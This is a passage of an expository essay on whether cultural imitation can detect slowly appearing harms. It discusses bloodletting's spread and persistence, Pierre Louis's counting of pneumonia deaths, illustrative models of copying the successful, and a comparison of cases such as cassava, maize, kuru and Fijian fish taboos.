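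### How cultural attraction works

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues developed the idea of cultural attraction because they doubted that people mainly copy one another. On their view, learners rebuild much of what they learn. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes from a lecturer who misspells a word. The student writes the word correctly without thinking. If most people alter what they learn in the same direction, a population can settle on one form even though nobody copies accurately.

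Colour words show the same process. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but one kind of red stands out to the human eye, so they end up with much the same idea of a typical red. No shade of crimson stands out as much, and people's ideas of "crimson" vary more.

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. Someone who keeps copying the copies will eventually get a black sheet, which the machine will then copy perfectly. A visitor who came in at that point would think the photocopier worked well. In the same way, a custom that stays the same for centuries may look faithfully copied when people are actually drifting back to a form that suits their minds.

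Sperber calls such a form an attractor, meaning a statistical pattern in which changes towards the form are more likely than changes away from it. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, finds that researchers use the word in four senses. Some mean the way individuals alter what they learn, and others mean whatever form becomes more common or the state in which a population settles. If an attractor is just a practice that has become common, calling bloodletting an attractor does not explain why it became common. That explanation needs separate evidence that people find the idea appealing.

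Morin (2011) also argues, in *When does psychology drive culture?*, that appeal matters most when a tradition passes through many people who each reach only a few others. An institution or a famous author can keep a less appealing idea alive by teaching it to thousands, but that influence may fade. The scholar Erasmus published a bestselling guide to manners in the sixteenth century. Most of his rules against disgusting behaviour are still followed, while most of the others have lapsed.

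### Bleeding in unrelated cultures

*Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) compares three explanations for the practice: it may have worked, prestigious doctors may have persuaded people to use it, or people may find the idea naturally appealing. Mercier also took part in the dispute over cassava.

Researchers searched eHRAF, a large database of anthropologists' reports, and found healers drawing blood in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. Because related cultures are not independent cases, they also checked a sample of one culture from each of 60 regions, and 15 of those cultures practiced bloodletting. Cultures used it for different illnesses and in different ways, which is hard to explain if it spread because it cured a specific illness. Galen's prestige can't explain it among peoples who knew nothing of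 European medicine. Some of them may have learned it from outsiders before an anthropologist arrived, but the variety of methods makes borrowing a poor explanation for every case.

Detailed descriptions of bloodletting were available for 14 cultures. In 10 of these, people spoke of "bad blood" that had to come out. Patients never bled themselves, and healers didn't use bleeding against witchcraft. In 11 of the cultures, healers at least sometimes cut close to the pain, for example on the forehead for a headache. The idea is that something harmful is inside the body where it hurts, and a healer can let it out. Many peoples could have thought of this independently.

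The researchers then tested whether the idea appeals to people who don't practise it. They recruited Americans online for transmission chains, in which one person reads a short story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, likens this method to the game of broken telephone.

In the first two experiments, stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common therapies. When the healer in a story cut the patient far from the pain, people retelling it often moved the cut to the sore place. They made the opposite change much less often. The third experiment started with a story about an accidental cut, and retelling could turn it into a story about bloodletting.

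The third result suggests that the treatment might begin when someone with a headache cuts his forehead by accident and then feels better. But most Americans have heard of bloodletting, so the participants may have been recognising an old treatment. That objection is weaker for the moving cuts, because doctors usually opened a vein in the arm in the bloodletting Americans know about. A larger problem is that remembering a story about bleeding is very different from letting someone open a vein, so the experiments are good evidence that the idea spreads easily but weaker evidence that sick people would accept the treatment.

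Europe was the only continent where healers more often cut away from the pain than near it. This fits Morin's argument about famous authors. European doctors learned from books, and few people would think of treating the liver through the right hand unless an authority like Galen had recommended it. Brissot's campaign to bleed on the side of the illness was a change in the direction the experiments would lead us to expect. So prestige probably explains much of the European version, while the appeal of the idea helps to explain why so many other peoples bled their sick.

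Miton and colleagues leave open why 45 of the 60 cultures in the regional sample had no recorded bloodletting. Anthropologists may have overlooked it in some of them. Morin's general answer is that an attractive idea needs only an advantage over competing ideas, as salty food has over unsalted food, and doesn't have to spread everywhere. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone can say what distinguishes the cultures with bloodletting from those without it. The idea's appeal also can't explain why European doctors took blood by the litre, or why they gave up the practice in the nineteenth century, when human minds were much the same.

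### Why doctors did not see the harm

People tend to send for a doctor when they feel worst, so they often improve afterwards, with or without treatment. In 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after being stabbed in the chest. Over the following weeks his doctors drew another 4.8 litres and applied leeches that may have taken a litre more. He survived, and his physician concluded that the bleeding had saved his life.

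Doctors learned little from their patients' deaths. Suppose pneumonia kills 25 percent of patients who aren't bled and 33 percent of those who are. A doctor who bled 12 patients would lose four on average instead of three. He could not notice the one extra death, especially if he bled everyone and had nobody to compare them with.

Doctors also took the most blood from the sickest patients, so when one died, the illness was an obvious explanation. Even a doctor who noticed that heavily bled patients died more often could reasonably have said that he had bled them heavily because they were dying.

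De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, suggest that bleeding could have made a doctor's former patients look healthier. Suppose that without treatment 80 of 100 patients would recover fully and 20 would live on as invalids. If bleeding killed 17 of them, 15 invalids and two who would have recovered, 78 of the 83 survivors (94 percent) would be healthy, compared with 80 percent without treatment. A doctor who judged bleeding by the former patients he met would therefore think well of it.

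Patients can distort a treatment's reputation too, if those who do well talk about it more than those who don't. De Barra and his colleagues tested this with customer reviews on Amazon. After about six months on the Atkins diet, 93 percent of 69 reviewers reported losing at least 10 kilograms, but only 27 percent of 71 participants in a clinical trial had lost that much. The gap was similar across 15 years of reviews, which makes a burst of fake ones an unlikely cause. Part of the gap may exist because people stay on a diet longer when it is working for them.

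The reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for fertility had a similar bias. In the first month, 100 of 190 reviewers reported a pregnancy, compared with 129 of 340 women in a study of couples trying to conceive. The reviewers' pregnancy rate should have been lower, since many had already been trying for about a year and the pills probably have little effect.

Biased reviews also changed what people chose. When 100 people were asked to pick between two diets, most preferred the one with typical Amazon reviews to the one whose reviews matched the clinical results. In a second experiment, people showed the same preference when the reviews differed only in how favourable they were, but no preference when the reviews differed only in the weight lost. De Barra and colleagues also proved mathematically that a worse treatment can gain the better reputation when people don't report bad results.

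This evidence applies only partly to bloodletting. Disappointed dieters can keep quiet about their results, and patients who stayed weak for months after bloodletting could have done the same, but neighbours would have noticed the deaths. The better explanation for why those deaths didn't discredit bloodletting is that people blamed the disease.

De Barra argues in *Why is folk medical knowledge rarely useful?* that until the late nineteenth century medicine "rarely produced treatments that benefited anyone besides the doctor". Traditional medicine did find some that worked. Healers in West Africa used smallpox scabs to give people a mild infection that protected them later, and the malaria drug artemisinin comes from an ancient Chinese remedy.

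### Louis counts his patients

Pierre Louis, a doctor in Paris, doubted Broussais's theory and tested it by grouping similar patients and counting what happened to them, which he called the numerical method. He had spent years collecting case records at the hospital of La Charité, and he chose 77 people from them who had been in perfect health before they caught pneumonia. His diagnoses seem to have been sound, since 43 modern chest physicians who read his description of a case all agreed with his definition of the disease.

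All 77 patients had been bled, so Louis compared those first bled early with those first bled late. He published the results in 1828 and expanded them into a book in 1835. *Pierre Charles Alexandre Louis* gives the number of deaths in each group.

| First bleeding | Patients | Average age | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 of the illness | 41 | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 38 | 9 | 25% |

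If bleeding helped, patients bled sooner should have done better. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd", although early bleeding did seem to shorten the illness by three days on average.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It can't show whether bleeding was worse than no bleeding, because every patient was bled. Louis noticed that nearly twice as many patients over fifty had been bled on the first day as later, and older people were more likely to die. The groups were also small. The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia, who wrote the James Lind Library article, calculates a p-value of 0.07, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100.

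Louis also worried that patients in the late group might already have been through the worst of the disease. He found no difference in the severity of the two groups' symptoms, but the groups still weren't comparable, because a patient had to be alive and still ill on the fifth day to be in the late group. Anyone who died or recovered sooner could only be in the early group. Even if the timing of the bleeding made no difference, the late group would have a lower death rate and longer illnesses, as Louis found. This bias probably explains only part of the gap in deaths, since pneumonia usually lasted longer than four days.

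Brabin, in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, finds a similar pattern in nineteenth-century data. Patients who were bled died more often on average, but those who were bled early and lost more iron recovered faster. Many bacteria need iron to grow, so losing some might have helped a patient fight the infection. But if bleeding killed the patients who would have recovered slowly, the average recovery time among survivors would also be shorter.

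Louis concluded only that bleeding had limited benefits. He thought doctors should still use it for severe inflammation of an important organ, and he preferred the lancet to leeches. He was more radical about method, and described a better test in which doctors would take 500 patients "indiscriminately" during an epidemic, give them one treatment, and give another 500 a different one. In the previous century, British physicians had begun to count the results of treatments, though nobody knows whether Louis had read them.

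A trial of that size would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 25 to 33 percent, and doctors would have known within weeks whether each patient had survived. They also knew who had been bled and when, so they lacked only enough patients and a fair comparison. Counting can reveal a harm that acts within days but is obscured by chance, provided someone thinks to count. A trial of the cassava shortcut would take ten years, and somebody would first have to suspect the food. When a harm takes years to appear, people may not know which of their customs to test.

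### Decades of resistance

Many doctors were unimpressed by Louis's figures, and some refused to give up a treatment that tradition and their own experience supported. In 1838 a lecturer at the Royal College of Physicians in London still said that it was hardly possible to value judicious bloodletting too highly. Doctors also had practical reasons to keep bleeding patients. They had few treatments that worked, and families expected them to do something. A doctor who only waited for the patient to recover could look timid and might struggle to justify his fee.

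It is unclear how much Louis changed. Morabia points out that Broussais's theory had already lost support before Louis's book appeared. Carter writes in *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine* that European doctors almost completely abandoned bloodletting within one generation in the mid-nineteenth century, without much debate. In Edinburgh they had largely stopped before anyone there challenged the theory behind it. The physician John Hughes Bennett thought they had stopped because bleeding didn't work, but others disagreed.

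From the 1880s several prominent doctors tried to revive bloodletting for a narrower range of illnesses. One of them was William Osler, whose textbook *The Principles and Practice of Medicine* still recommended it in its 1923 edition, four years after his death.

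## Can copying the successful detect a harm that appears years later?

Louis needed hospital records and a count to raise doubts about bloodletting, even though its harm came within days. The peoples who lived on cassava, maize and reef fish kept no such records. If imitation protected them, it did so through many casual comparisons, in which one person saw another doing well and copied her. The following model is only an illustration of how much a population might learn this way, and its numbers are guesses.

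### Comparing two people

Suppose a share p of a population follows a protective practice. The practice has a visible burden c, such as extra hours of work, and a benefit d, such as better health, that shows only later in life. Each young learner observes two people at random and copies whichever seems better off. A share w of the people she might observe are old enough to show the benefit, so on average a follower looks better off than a non-follower by wd − c. Luck, wealth and unrelated illness also affect how well off people look, and the model treats these as random noise with a standard deviation of σ, roughly the typical distance between one person and the average.

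A comparison changes nothing unless one of the two people follows the practice and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The follower then looks better off with probability Φ((wd − c)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The √2 is there because both people's appearance is noisy. Each generation, p therefore changes by

p(1 − p)[2Φ((wd − c)/(σ√2)) − 1]

The table uses a benefit half as large as the noise (d = 0.5σ) and generations of 25 years.

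| Share old enough to show the benefit (w) | Visible cost (c) | Chance that the follower looks better off | Time to spread from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05σ | 53% | about 160 generations (4,000 years) |
| 1 (learners observe only elders) | 0.05σ | 62% | 36 or 37 generations (about 900 years) |
| 0.3 | 0.2σ | 49% | never, because the practice dies out |

Imitation can therefore detect a delayed benefit in principle, but in the first row each comparison is barely more accurate than chance. The practice spreads only if wd is greater than c. Delay reduces the benefit learners see but not the cost, so at w = 0.3 a practice whose cost is a third of its benefit will disappear. Anything that raises the cost has the same effect, as hunger did when African families shortened their preparation of cassava.

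Cassava has been in Africa for about 400 years, or 16 generations. In that time, a practice in the first row would spread from 1 percent of people to between 2 and 3 percent. If learners observed only elders, it would reach about a quarter of people. African cooks adopted good methods across large regions faster than that, so they probably also relied on faster cues, such as the bitterness of the root or the sickness that follows a bad meal.

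A benefit of 0.5σ is also a high estimate for a rare disease. Suppose that skipping a step cripples one extra person in a hundred, and that a crippled person looks worse off by 3σ. The average benefit of keeping the step is then only 0.03σ. At w = 0.3, even a practice that had no drawbacks would need about 1,800 generations to spread, which is longer than people have farmed.

Imitation removes a custom just as slowly. In the third row, a practice would take about 85 generations, more than 2,000 years, to fall from 99 percent to 90 percent. So a custom's long survival is poor evidence that it is useful, at least if nothing stronger than casual imitation could have ended it.

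### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is what people notice for themselves. A cook who can taste the difference, or who thinks about what she sees, doesn't have to wait until she can copy healthier neighbours. The model also leaves out migration, copying errors, and how much children learn from their parents.

Some omissions make the model too optimistic. Learners can't observe the dead, so a shortcut that kills some people can seem safe if the survivors look healthy, as could happen with bloodletting. Young adults also tend to look more vigorous than old ones, so a learner who copies the healthiest-looking person will often choose someone too young to show the benefit, whatever that person eats.

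Copying elders, such as the "wise women" of Fiji, helps only if learners compare one elder with another. If they defer to every old person equally, they learn older customs but not which ones work.

Luck also matters, since the formula describes a large population and a new practice may begin with one woman. In the first row, such a practice would die out by chance about nine times in ten, because nobody happened to copy her or nobody copied the few who did.

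A little conformity would be an even greater obstacle. *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments* (Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich, 2012) gives Boyd and Richerson's formula for it, which adds Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1) to p, the share of people with a practice. D measures the strength of the conformity and can be as high as 1. At D = 0.1, a practice followed by 60 percent of people attracts only 60.5 percent of learners. Yet adding even this slight effect to the first row of the table makes the protective practice decline whenever fewer than about 22 percent of people follow it. Conformity would then protect the practice above that level, but something else would have to raise it that far.

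Imitation can also spread customs that do nothing, as when the nephew copied every feature of his uncle's bow. In an example of this "hitch-hiking" from *Model 4*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, a useless trait that successful people happen to share becomes nearly as common as the useful one. A village might copy a rich family's dangerous shortcut in the same way.

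### More people to copy, and more noise

Whether looking at more people helps a learner overcome the noise depends on how she uses the information. Crema and Lake (2015), in *Cultural Incubators and Spread of Innovation*, simulated people whose apparent success was the true worth of their practice plus normally distributed noise, as in the model above. In one test, a single innovator's practice was worth 3 and everyone else's was worth 1. When learners copied whoever looked best in the whole population, the better practice was more likely to disappear in larger populations.

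This happens because a large group contains some very lucky people. With σ = 1, the luckiest of 150 people with the ordinary practice usually looks better off than the innovator. Learners then copy the lucky person and lose the better practice.

In a second test, 1,000 simulated people could improve their practices over 1,000 rounds, with each improvement worth 1. When there was almost no noise, copying the best person in a large circle worked far better than anything else. Once the noise level, σ, rose above about 1.5, people with large circles did better by picking someone at random and copying them only if they looked better off. Those who always copied the best improved fastest in circles of intermediate size.

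Slow harms are a case of high noise, because the visible difference between a good and a bad practice is small compared with everything else that affects health. Crema and Lake's result suggests that a protective practice might survive its early years more easily in a fairly isolated community than in a well-connected region. In their model, a larger total population still helped, because it produced more improvements to copy. Itao's *Diversity-regulated cumulative cultural evolution* reports a related result from a different model, in which choosing teachers less selectively can improve what a population learns.

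A learner who reasoned perfectly would also be slow to take up a rare practice. According to *Evolution of Social Learning with Payoff and Content Bias* (2021), she should give a difference in success less weight when almost everyone she observes does the same thing, because she has seen few examples of the alternative. If she observes ten people, a given difference should count about a third as much when one of them follows the practice as when five do. This caution is sensible, but it slows the spread of a good practice while it is rare and most likely to disappear by chance.

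In the same paper's simulations, attending to other people's success helped most when individuals could learn little on their own and conditions changed quickly. It helped less as the evidence of success became noisier. The paper is mainly about solutions that are hard to discover but whose benefits "are easy to observe", unlike the benefits of avoiding a slow poison.

Nakahashi and colleagues compared four ways of learning in environments that varied either from place to place or over time: learning alone, copying at random, conforming to the majority, and copying the most successful behavior. When the environment varied from place to place, conformity usually won because it kept out migrants' unsuitable customs. Copying the most successful behavior never became established there if it was more burdensome than conforming. When the environment changed over time, conformity did much worse,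 and copying the most successful behavior could take over.

The number of variants of a custom also mattered. If there are ten, and the nine worse ones are equally common, conformists will favour the best one once more than a tenth of people use it, because it is then more common than any other. With only two variants, the better one needs a majority. A village with many recipes might therefore settle on a good one more easily than a village divided between two.

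These results apply only partly to slow harms. The model assumes that people who learn for themselves always find the right practice, and that people who copy the most successful practice always identify it correctly. Both assumptions are unrealistic for a disease that takes ten years to appear. Nakahashi and colleagues accept that conforming can be the better strategy when information about how well practices work is noisy.

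### Cures that spread because they fail

In the models so far, a better practice looks at least slightly better on average. For medical treatments, the reverse can be true. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) starts from the fact that many people use a remedy only while they are ill. A useless remedy keeps them ill for longer, so more people see them using it and may copy them. But patients are also more likely to give up a remedy that doesn't seem to work.

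In the simplest version, the number of people who copy a patient is

copying rate / (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate)

Tanaka and colleagues assume that a patient attracts 12 copiers per year of illness and would recover in two months without treatment. With their figures, a useless remedy gains about 1.5 copiers per patient. A remedy that halves the length of the illness gains just under one, so it slowly disappears.

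This example uses an abandonment rate chosen to make a useless remedy do best, so it shows what is possible rather than typical. If patients give up faster on remedies that don't work, effective ones do best. Effective remedies also do better if people keep using them after recovery, or if the illness returns often enough for others to see patients using them again. The model assumes that observers can't judge whether a remedy works for other people, which is plausible for a mild illness that goes away on its own but less so for a broken leg.

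Preventive remedies are at a disadvantage in this model because people who use an effective one are seldom ill, so they seldom show it to anyone. This applies less to customs such as soaking cassava or cooking maize with lime, which people follow every day whether or not anyone is sick. Neighbours can regularly see the practice, but not the illness it prevents.

Impatience can also lead people to credit the wrong treatment. Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, considers patients who try one treatment, wait for a while, and switch to another if they aren't better. They credit their recovery to whichever treatment they tried last, even if an earlier, slower one cured them. Hong saw this during fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China, where many people turned to a traditional healer after hospital treatment had produced no visible improvement. When they recovered,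 they praised the healer, and many mentioned the hospital only when Hong asked.

His model assumes that everyone eventually recovers and that learners adopt the beliefs of the previous generation. Suppose one treatment takes 5 days on average and the other takes 10, with a standard deviation of 2 days for each. Hong's formula then gives the share of people who end up crediting the faster treatment:

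| How long patients wait before switching | Share who credit the faster treatment |
|---|---|
| 8 days | 93% |
| 5 days | 67% |
| 2 days | 52% |

When patients are very impatient, a treatment that works twice as fast has hardly any advantage in reputation. A slow harm takes years to appear, and no one waits that long before trying something else. At the other extreme, Hong gives the example of Western eye surgery, which people in southern China quickly accepted in the late nineteenth century because it worked almost at once.

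### What can act without anyone noticing

One way a practice can spread without depending on anyone's judgement is for its followers to raise more surviving children. Suppose they raise a fraction s more than other people, and all children copy their parents. If followers are a share p of this generation, their share of the next is p(1 + s)/(1 + sp). With 10 percent more surviving children, the practice goes from 1 to 99 percent of people in about 96 generations, or 2,400 years. With 1 percent more, it takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years.

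Children also learn from other adults, which weakens this process but does not necessarily reverse it. Sano and Takezawa (2025), in *Examining the Possibility of Maladaptive Cultural Evolution Through Oblique Transmission*, simulated populations of 1,000 people in which each child copied either its parent or a random adult. People with the better practice had either 10 percent more children or twice as many. When the environment did not change, harmful practices remained in the minority, at no more than about 20 percent under the conditions Sano and Takezawa considered realistic.

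The result changed when children found the harmful practice more attractive. If they were twice as likely to copy it, the practice could become the norm. In one case it reached 89 percent even though it reduced the number of children by about a tenth. A 5 percent preference made little difference. So a practice with strong appeal, as bloodletting may have, can spread despite causing a moderate loss of children.

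Selection of this kind works when a disease kills children or young parents. It has little effect on a nerve disease that begins at sixty, except through the loss of help that grandparents would have given. It also stops working when a practice spreads mainly through schools, markets or famous healers, because the number of people who learn it no longer depends on how many children its followers have.

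Competition between groups might work faster, although it had too little time to end the Fore's funeral feasts. Comparing whole villages reduces the noise because individual luck averages out. Suppose everyone in one village of 100 follows the practice in the first row of the first table, and nobody in another village of 100 does. The village with the practice looks better off about 76 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when one person with the practice is compared with one person without it.

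But villages also differ in soil, fishing, trade and exposure to war, and those differences don't average out. If they add noise of 0.5σ between villages, the figure drops to about 56 percent. Marriage between villages also reduces the differences in custom that the process depends on.

There is evidence that people copy successful groups. Takezawa, in *Cognition, Culture, and Social Evolution*, lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Kido on cooperation spreading this way. But cooperation should be easier to copy than a protection against slow disease, because a group can usually see the results of working together fairly soon.

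Punishment can keep a practice going even when the practice has no visible benefit. Among Turkana herders, men who refuse to go on cattle raids risk a beating from others of their age (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024, *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*). Rewards have the same effect. Among the Ache, a teenage boy who joins a successful hunt gets an adult's share of the meat, and one who stays at home may get nothing. In both cases, people who follow the norm end up better off, so copying those who do well also means copying the norm.

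In the illustrative model, penalizing non-followers could save the practice that dies out in the third row. Suppose the penalty is 0.2σ when everyone else follows the practice, and proportionately smaller when fewer people do. The practice will then spread once more than a quarter of people follow it. Below that level, too few people enforce the penalty for the practice to spread.

The same arithmetic works for a practice with no benefit at all. If it sets followers back by 0.2σ and the full penalty for not following it is 0.4σ, it will last once more than half the population follows it. Punishment can therefore preserve a useless or damaging custom just as well as one that protects people from a slow harm, so a population can't tell from the punishment which kind it has.

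Manning and colleagues also explain why conformity may not be enough. In their model, a shared bias pulls everyone towards certain behaviour. Their equations imply that, without punishment, a group settles somewhere between the most beneficial behaviour and the behaviour the bias favours, and ends up close to the latter if the benefit is almost invisible. Moderate conformity slows this drift but doesn't change where it ends. On this account, a tedious step with no noticeable benefit would be hard to maintain for centuries unless someone enforced it or people liked the result.

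### Improvement without understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technique they don't understand. They asked people in chains of five to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and how fast they had rolled. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster.

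This is good evidence that a technique can improve faster than people's understanding of it, but weaker evidence that understanding contributes nothing. Someone may have a useful feel for balance and still fail a written test. Someone adjusting a few weights on a wheel also has a short list of things to try, unlike someone inventing a cassava recipe. The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud have argued that reasoning about physical objects is central to technical progress, and that researchers who study imitation tend to overlook it. Derex's later work with Saral partly supports them, since people improved faster when there was a pattern they could understand.

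Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood looked for the same gap outside the laboratory by asking Hadza men in Tanzania, who make their own hunting bows, how changes in a bow's design would affect the way it shoots. The men understood some of the trade-offs and missed others. This fits Boyd's view that a tool can contain more knowledge than its makers have. But a critic can reasonably reply that the men knew a good deal, and that partial knowledge may have been enough to guide each improvement. The survey also can't show how much the bow's inventors understood, because the men inherited a finished design.

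The wheel and the bow both give quick feedback. In the illustrative model's terms, w is 1 and the noise is low, and copying the best works well under these conditions. *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, by Saral, Singh and colleagues, notes that improvement is slower when payoffs are noisy or delayed.

Even with quick feedback, imitators need different ideas to choose from. In one experiment with virtual plants, 77 percent of the solutions people tried were unique when the plants were grey, compared with 52 percent when coloured plants suggested an attractive but wasteful answer. Explanations can also narrow the search. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) found in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* that people who inherited a theory explored fewer alternatives, whether or not it was accurate.

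An experiment closer to the cassava case would hide the results from participants until they had chosen whom to copy. The fishing experiment came close, but the experimenters picked out the good advice, which no one in a village could have done for a harm that took ten years to appear.

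## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing the seven cases. In the table, maize has two rows because the outcome depended on where people grew it. For kuru and bloodletting, the cost of protection means the burden of giving up the custom. A generation is 25 years, and many of the entries are rough.

| Case | Delay | Size of harm | Immediate cue | Visible cost of protection | Generations available | Surroundings | Outcome |
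|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Amazon | Years | Goitre and nerve damage, rate unknown | Bitterness, quick sickness, taste of the bread | A quarter of a woman's day | More than 80 | Mostly stable | Protected |
| Cassava, Africa | Weeks to decades | Paralysis in 1–5% of people in affected areas | Bitterness, quick sickness | Extra days without food or income | About 16 | Drought, war, new markets | Often protected, but not in crises |
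| Maize, Mexico | About six months | Pellagra, sometimes fatal | Loose hulls, better dough | Lime and a little lost grain | More than 100 | Mostly stable | Protected |
| Maize, Europe and the American South | About six months | At its peak, 7,000 deaths a year in the South | The same, but of little use to these cooks | An unfamiliar way of cooking | About 8 in Europe | New crop, later new mills | Not protected |
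| Fish taboos, Fiji | Unknown for the child | Plausible but unmeasured | Adults fall ill within a day or two | Some prized fish | At least 3 | Mostly stable | Partly protected |
| Incest taboos | Years | Survival about 16% lower for siblings' children, 4% for cousins' | Growing up together | Fewer possible spouses | Hundreds or more | Harm always present | Sibling marriage rare, cousin marriage common |
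| Kuru | About 12 years | About a quarter of South Fore women | None | Neglecting a duty to the dead | About 2 | New disease | Fore unprotected, some neighbours protected |
| Bloodletting | Days | Extra deaths, number unknown | Misleading, since many patients recovered | Seeming to do nothing for the sick | About 90 | Mostly stable | Unprotected until the nineteenth century |

### Time, stability and imitation

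The number of generations a culture had is a poor predictor of whether it learned to guard against a harm. Doctors bled their patients for about 90 generations, while African cooks found good ways of preparing cassava in 16 at most, and some of the Fore's neighbours stopped eating kuru victims within one. People in the Amazon and Mexico did have a long time, but nobody knows how much of it they needed.

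Stability explains the cases somewhat better. Protection failed in Africa during droughts and wars, in Europe when maize was a new crop, and among the Fore when the disease was new. But stability did not end bloodletting. It seems to help people keep a good custom more than find one. Even that is uncertain, because drought and new markets also made it harder to prepare cassava safely.

The table has no column for imitation of successful people because nobody has measured it in most of the cases. Even in the Fijian study, where women said whom they had learned from, it's unclear whether they learned from healthier families. Such imitation is central to Henrich's theory, but it's the condition with the least evidence from real populations.

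### Whether an immediate cue matters more

An immediate cue predicts the outcome better than time or stability. With Amazonian cassava, Mexican maize, Fijian fish and sibling marriage, people noticed something at once that steered them towards the safer choice. The Fore had no such cue, doctors had a misleading one, and European cooks had little use for loose maize hulls. African cassava is the exception, because cooks there had the same cues as Amazonians but took shortcuts under pressure from hunger or trade.

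This is only suggestive. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of a cue from the effects of cost and stability. Researchers also identified the cues after they knew the outcomes, and almost any way of preparing food changes its taste or texture. Someone who didn't know which customs had worked could judge the cues more fairly.

Theory does give good reason to expect cues to matter, though. Hong and Henrich (2023), in *Evolving payoff currencies through the construction of causal theories*, simulated people who copy two traits, which they illustrate with the length of a hunter's arrows and the hour he sets out. A learner can copy the hunter who brings home the most meat, or he can copy the arrows of the hunter with the best aim. Aim depends less on luck than the catch does. In the simulations, judging by an intermediate sign such as aim worked best when the final result was noisy,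 selection was strong and learners were likely to pick the right sign.

The softness of maize kernels can serve a cook in the same way. But a sign that is slightly wrong leads people to a practice that is slightly wrong, and they have no reason to change it. In one version of the simulation, learners judge arrows by speed, although accuracy is what matters. The best arrow length is 0.5 on the model's scale for accuracy and 0.3 for speed. By the model's formula, learners who settled on 0.3 would lose 16 percent of what a good arrow adds to the hunt. Doctors who took fainting as a sign of successful bloodletting relied on a much worse sign.

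### Protection without a cue

None of the seven cases clearly shows copying alone protecting people from a harm that has no immediate cue. The best-known candidate is the removal of the last few percent of the cyanide from Amazonian bread, but the resting that removes it also improves the bread. Fijian women avoid eating sharks and turtles, which they don't consider poisonous, but nobody has shown that this makes their children healthier. Some of the Fore's neighbours apparently did protect themselves without a cue, but by suspecting contagion rather than by copying healthier people.

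Henrich thinks copying can work with a very weak signal. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he compared it to natural selection, which can act on tiny differences given enough time, and suggested that a small effect might take 1,000 years to spread. That is about 40 generations, close to the illustrative model's result for learners who observe only elders. People in the Amazon and Mexico had that long, but they also had cues, so we can't tell from their success which process was responsible.

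### Famous successes and missing failures

The share of successes in the table doesn't show how often old customs protect people, because the cases are not a random sample. Writers tell the story of Amazonian cassava because the recipe works, and the stories of kuru and bloodletting because those customs did so much damage.

Some failures may have left no record. A people that slowly poisoned itself might have dwindled, joined its neighbours or gone back to another crop. An anthropologist who arrived later would find no dangerous custom to describe. The surviving customs would then look wiser than the average custom was when people first adopted it.

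Searching through many customs also turns up coincidences. A match as good as the one between the Fijian taboos and the toxic fish would occur by chance about 1 time in 6,200, which is impressive because the Henrichs suspected fish poisoning in advance. Someone who searched through 6,200 similar pairings of a taboo with a local poison could expect about one match that good even if no taboo protected anyone.

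For a fair test, researchers would list customs, such as every pregnancy taboo in a random sample of societies, before knowing their effects. They would then compare the health of people who follow each custom with that of similar people who don't. They would also have to account for societies that share a custom because they are related or live close together.

Francis Galton raised this last problem more than 130 years ago. Bromham and Yaxley (2023) illustrate it in *Neighbours and relatives* with the finding that countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel Prizes. Northern Europe has many of both, and counting each of its countries separately makes the two seem connected. Similarly, suppose five hot countries all have spicier food than five cold ones. If all ten cuisines developed independently, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 252. If the hot countries inherited one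 cuisine and the cold countries another, there are only two independent cases, and the chance is 1 in 2.

Broad comparisons give little support to the idea that food taboos generally protect people from infection. Bromham and Yaxley cite a study by Wormley and Cohen that found no correlation between food taboos and how common disease-causing organisms were. *Food taboos during pregnancy* (Maggiulli et al., 2022) compares cultures and suggests that taboos are influenced instead by the pressures that diet puts on childbirth among farming peoples. Neither result counts against the idea that the Fijian taboos are protective, since those concern a toxin in fish.

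### Spices and hot climates

Researchers have come closer to a fair test with spices than with any of the seven cases. Many spices kill bacteria or slow their growth, and unrefrigerated meat spoils faster in hot countries. People who liked spicy food there might therefore have been healthier, and their recipes might have spread. Food poisoning usually sets in quickly, but a diner can't see that a spice has prevented it.

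For *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices* (1998), Billing and Sherman collected 4,578 meat recipes from 93 traditional cookbooks in 36 countries. They chose the books without regard to how spicy the recipes were and counted how often each of 43 spices appeared. They then compared spice use with average temperature, and looked up laboratory tests of 30 of the spices against bacteria.

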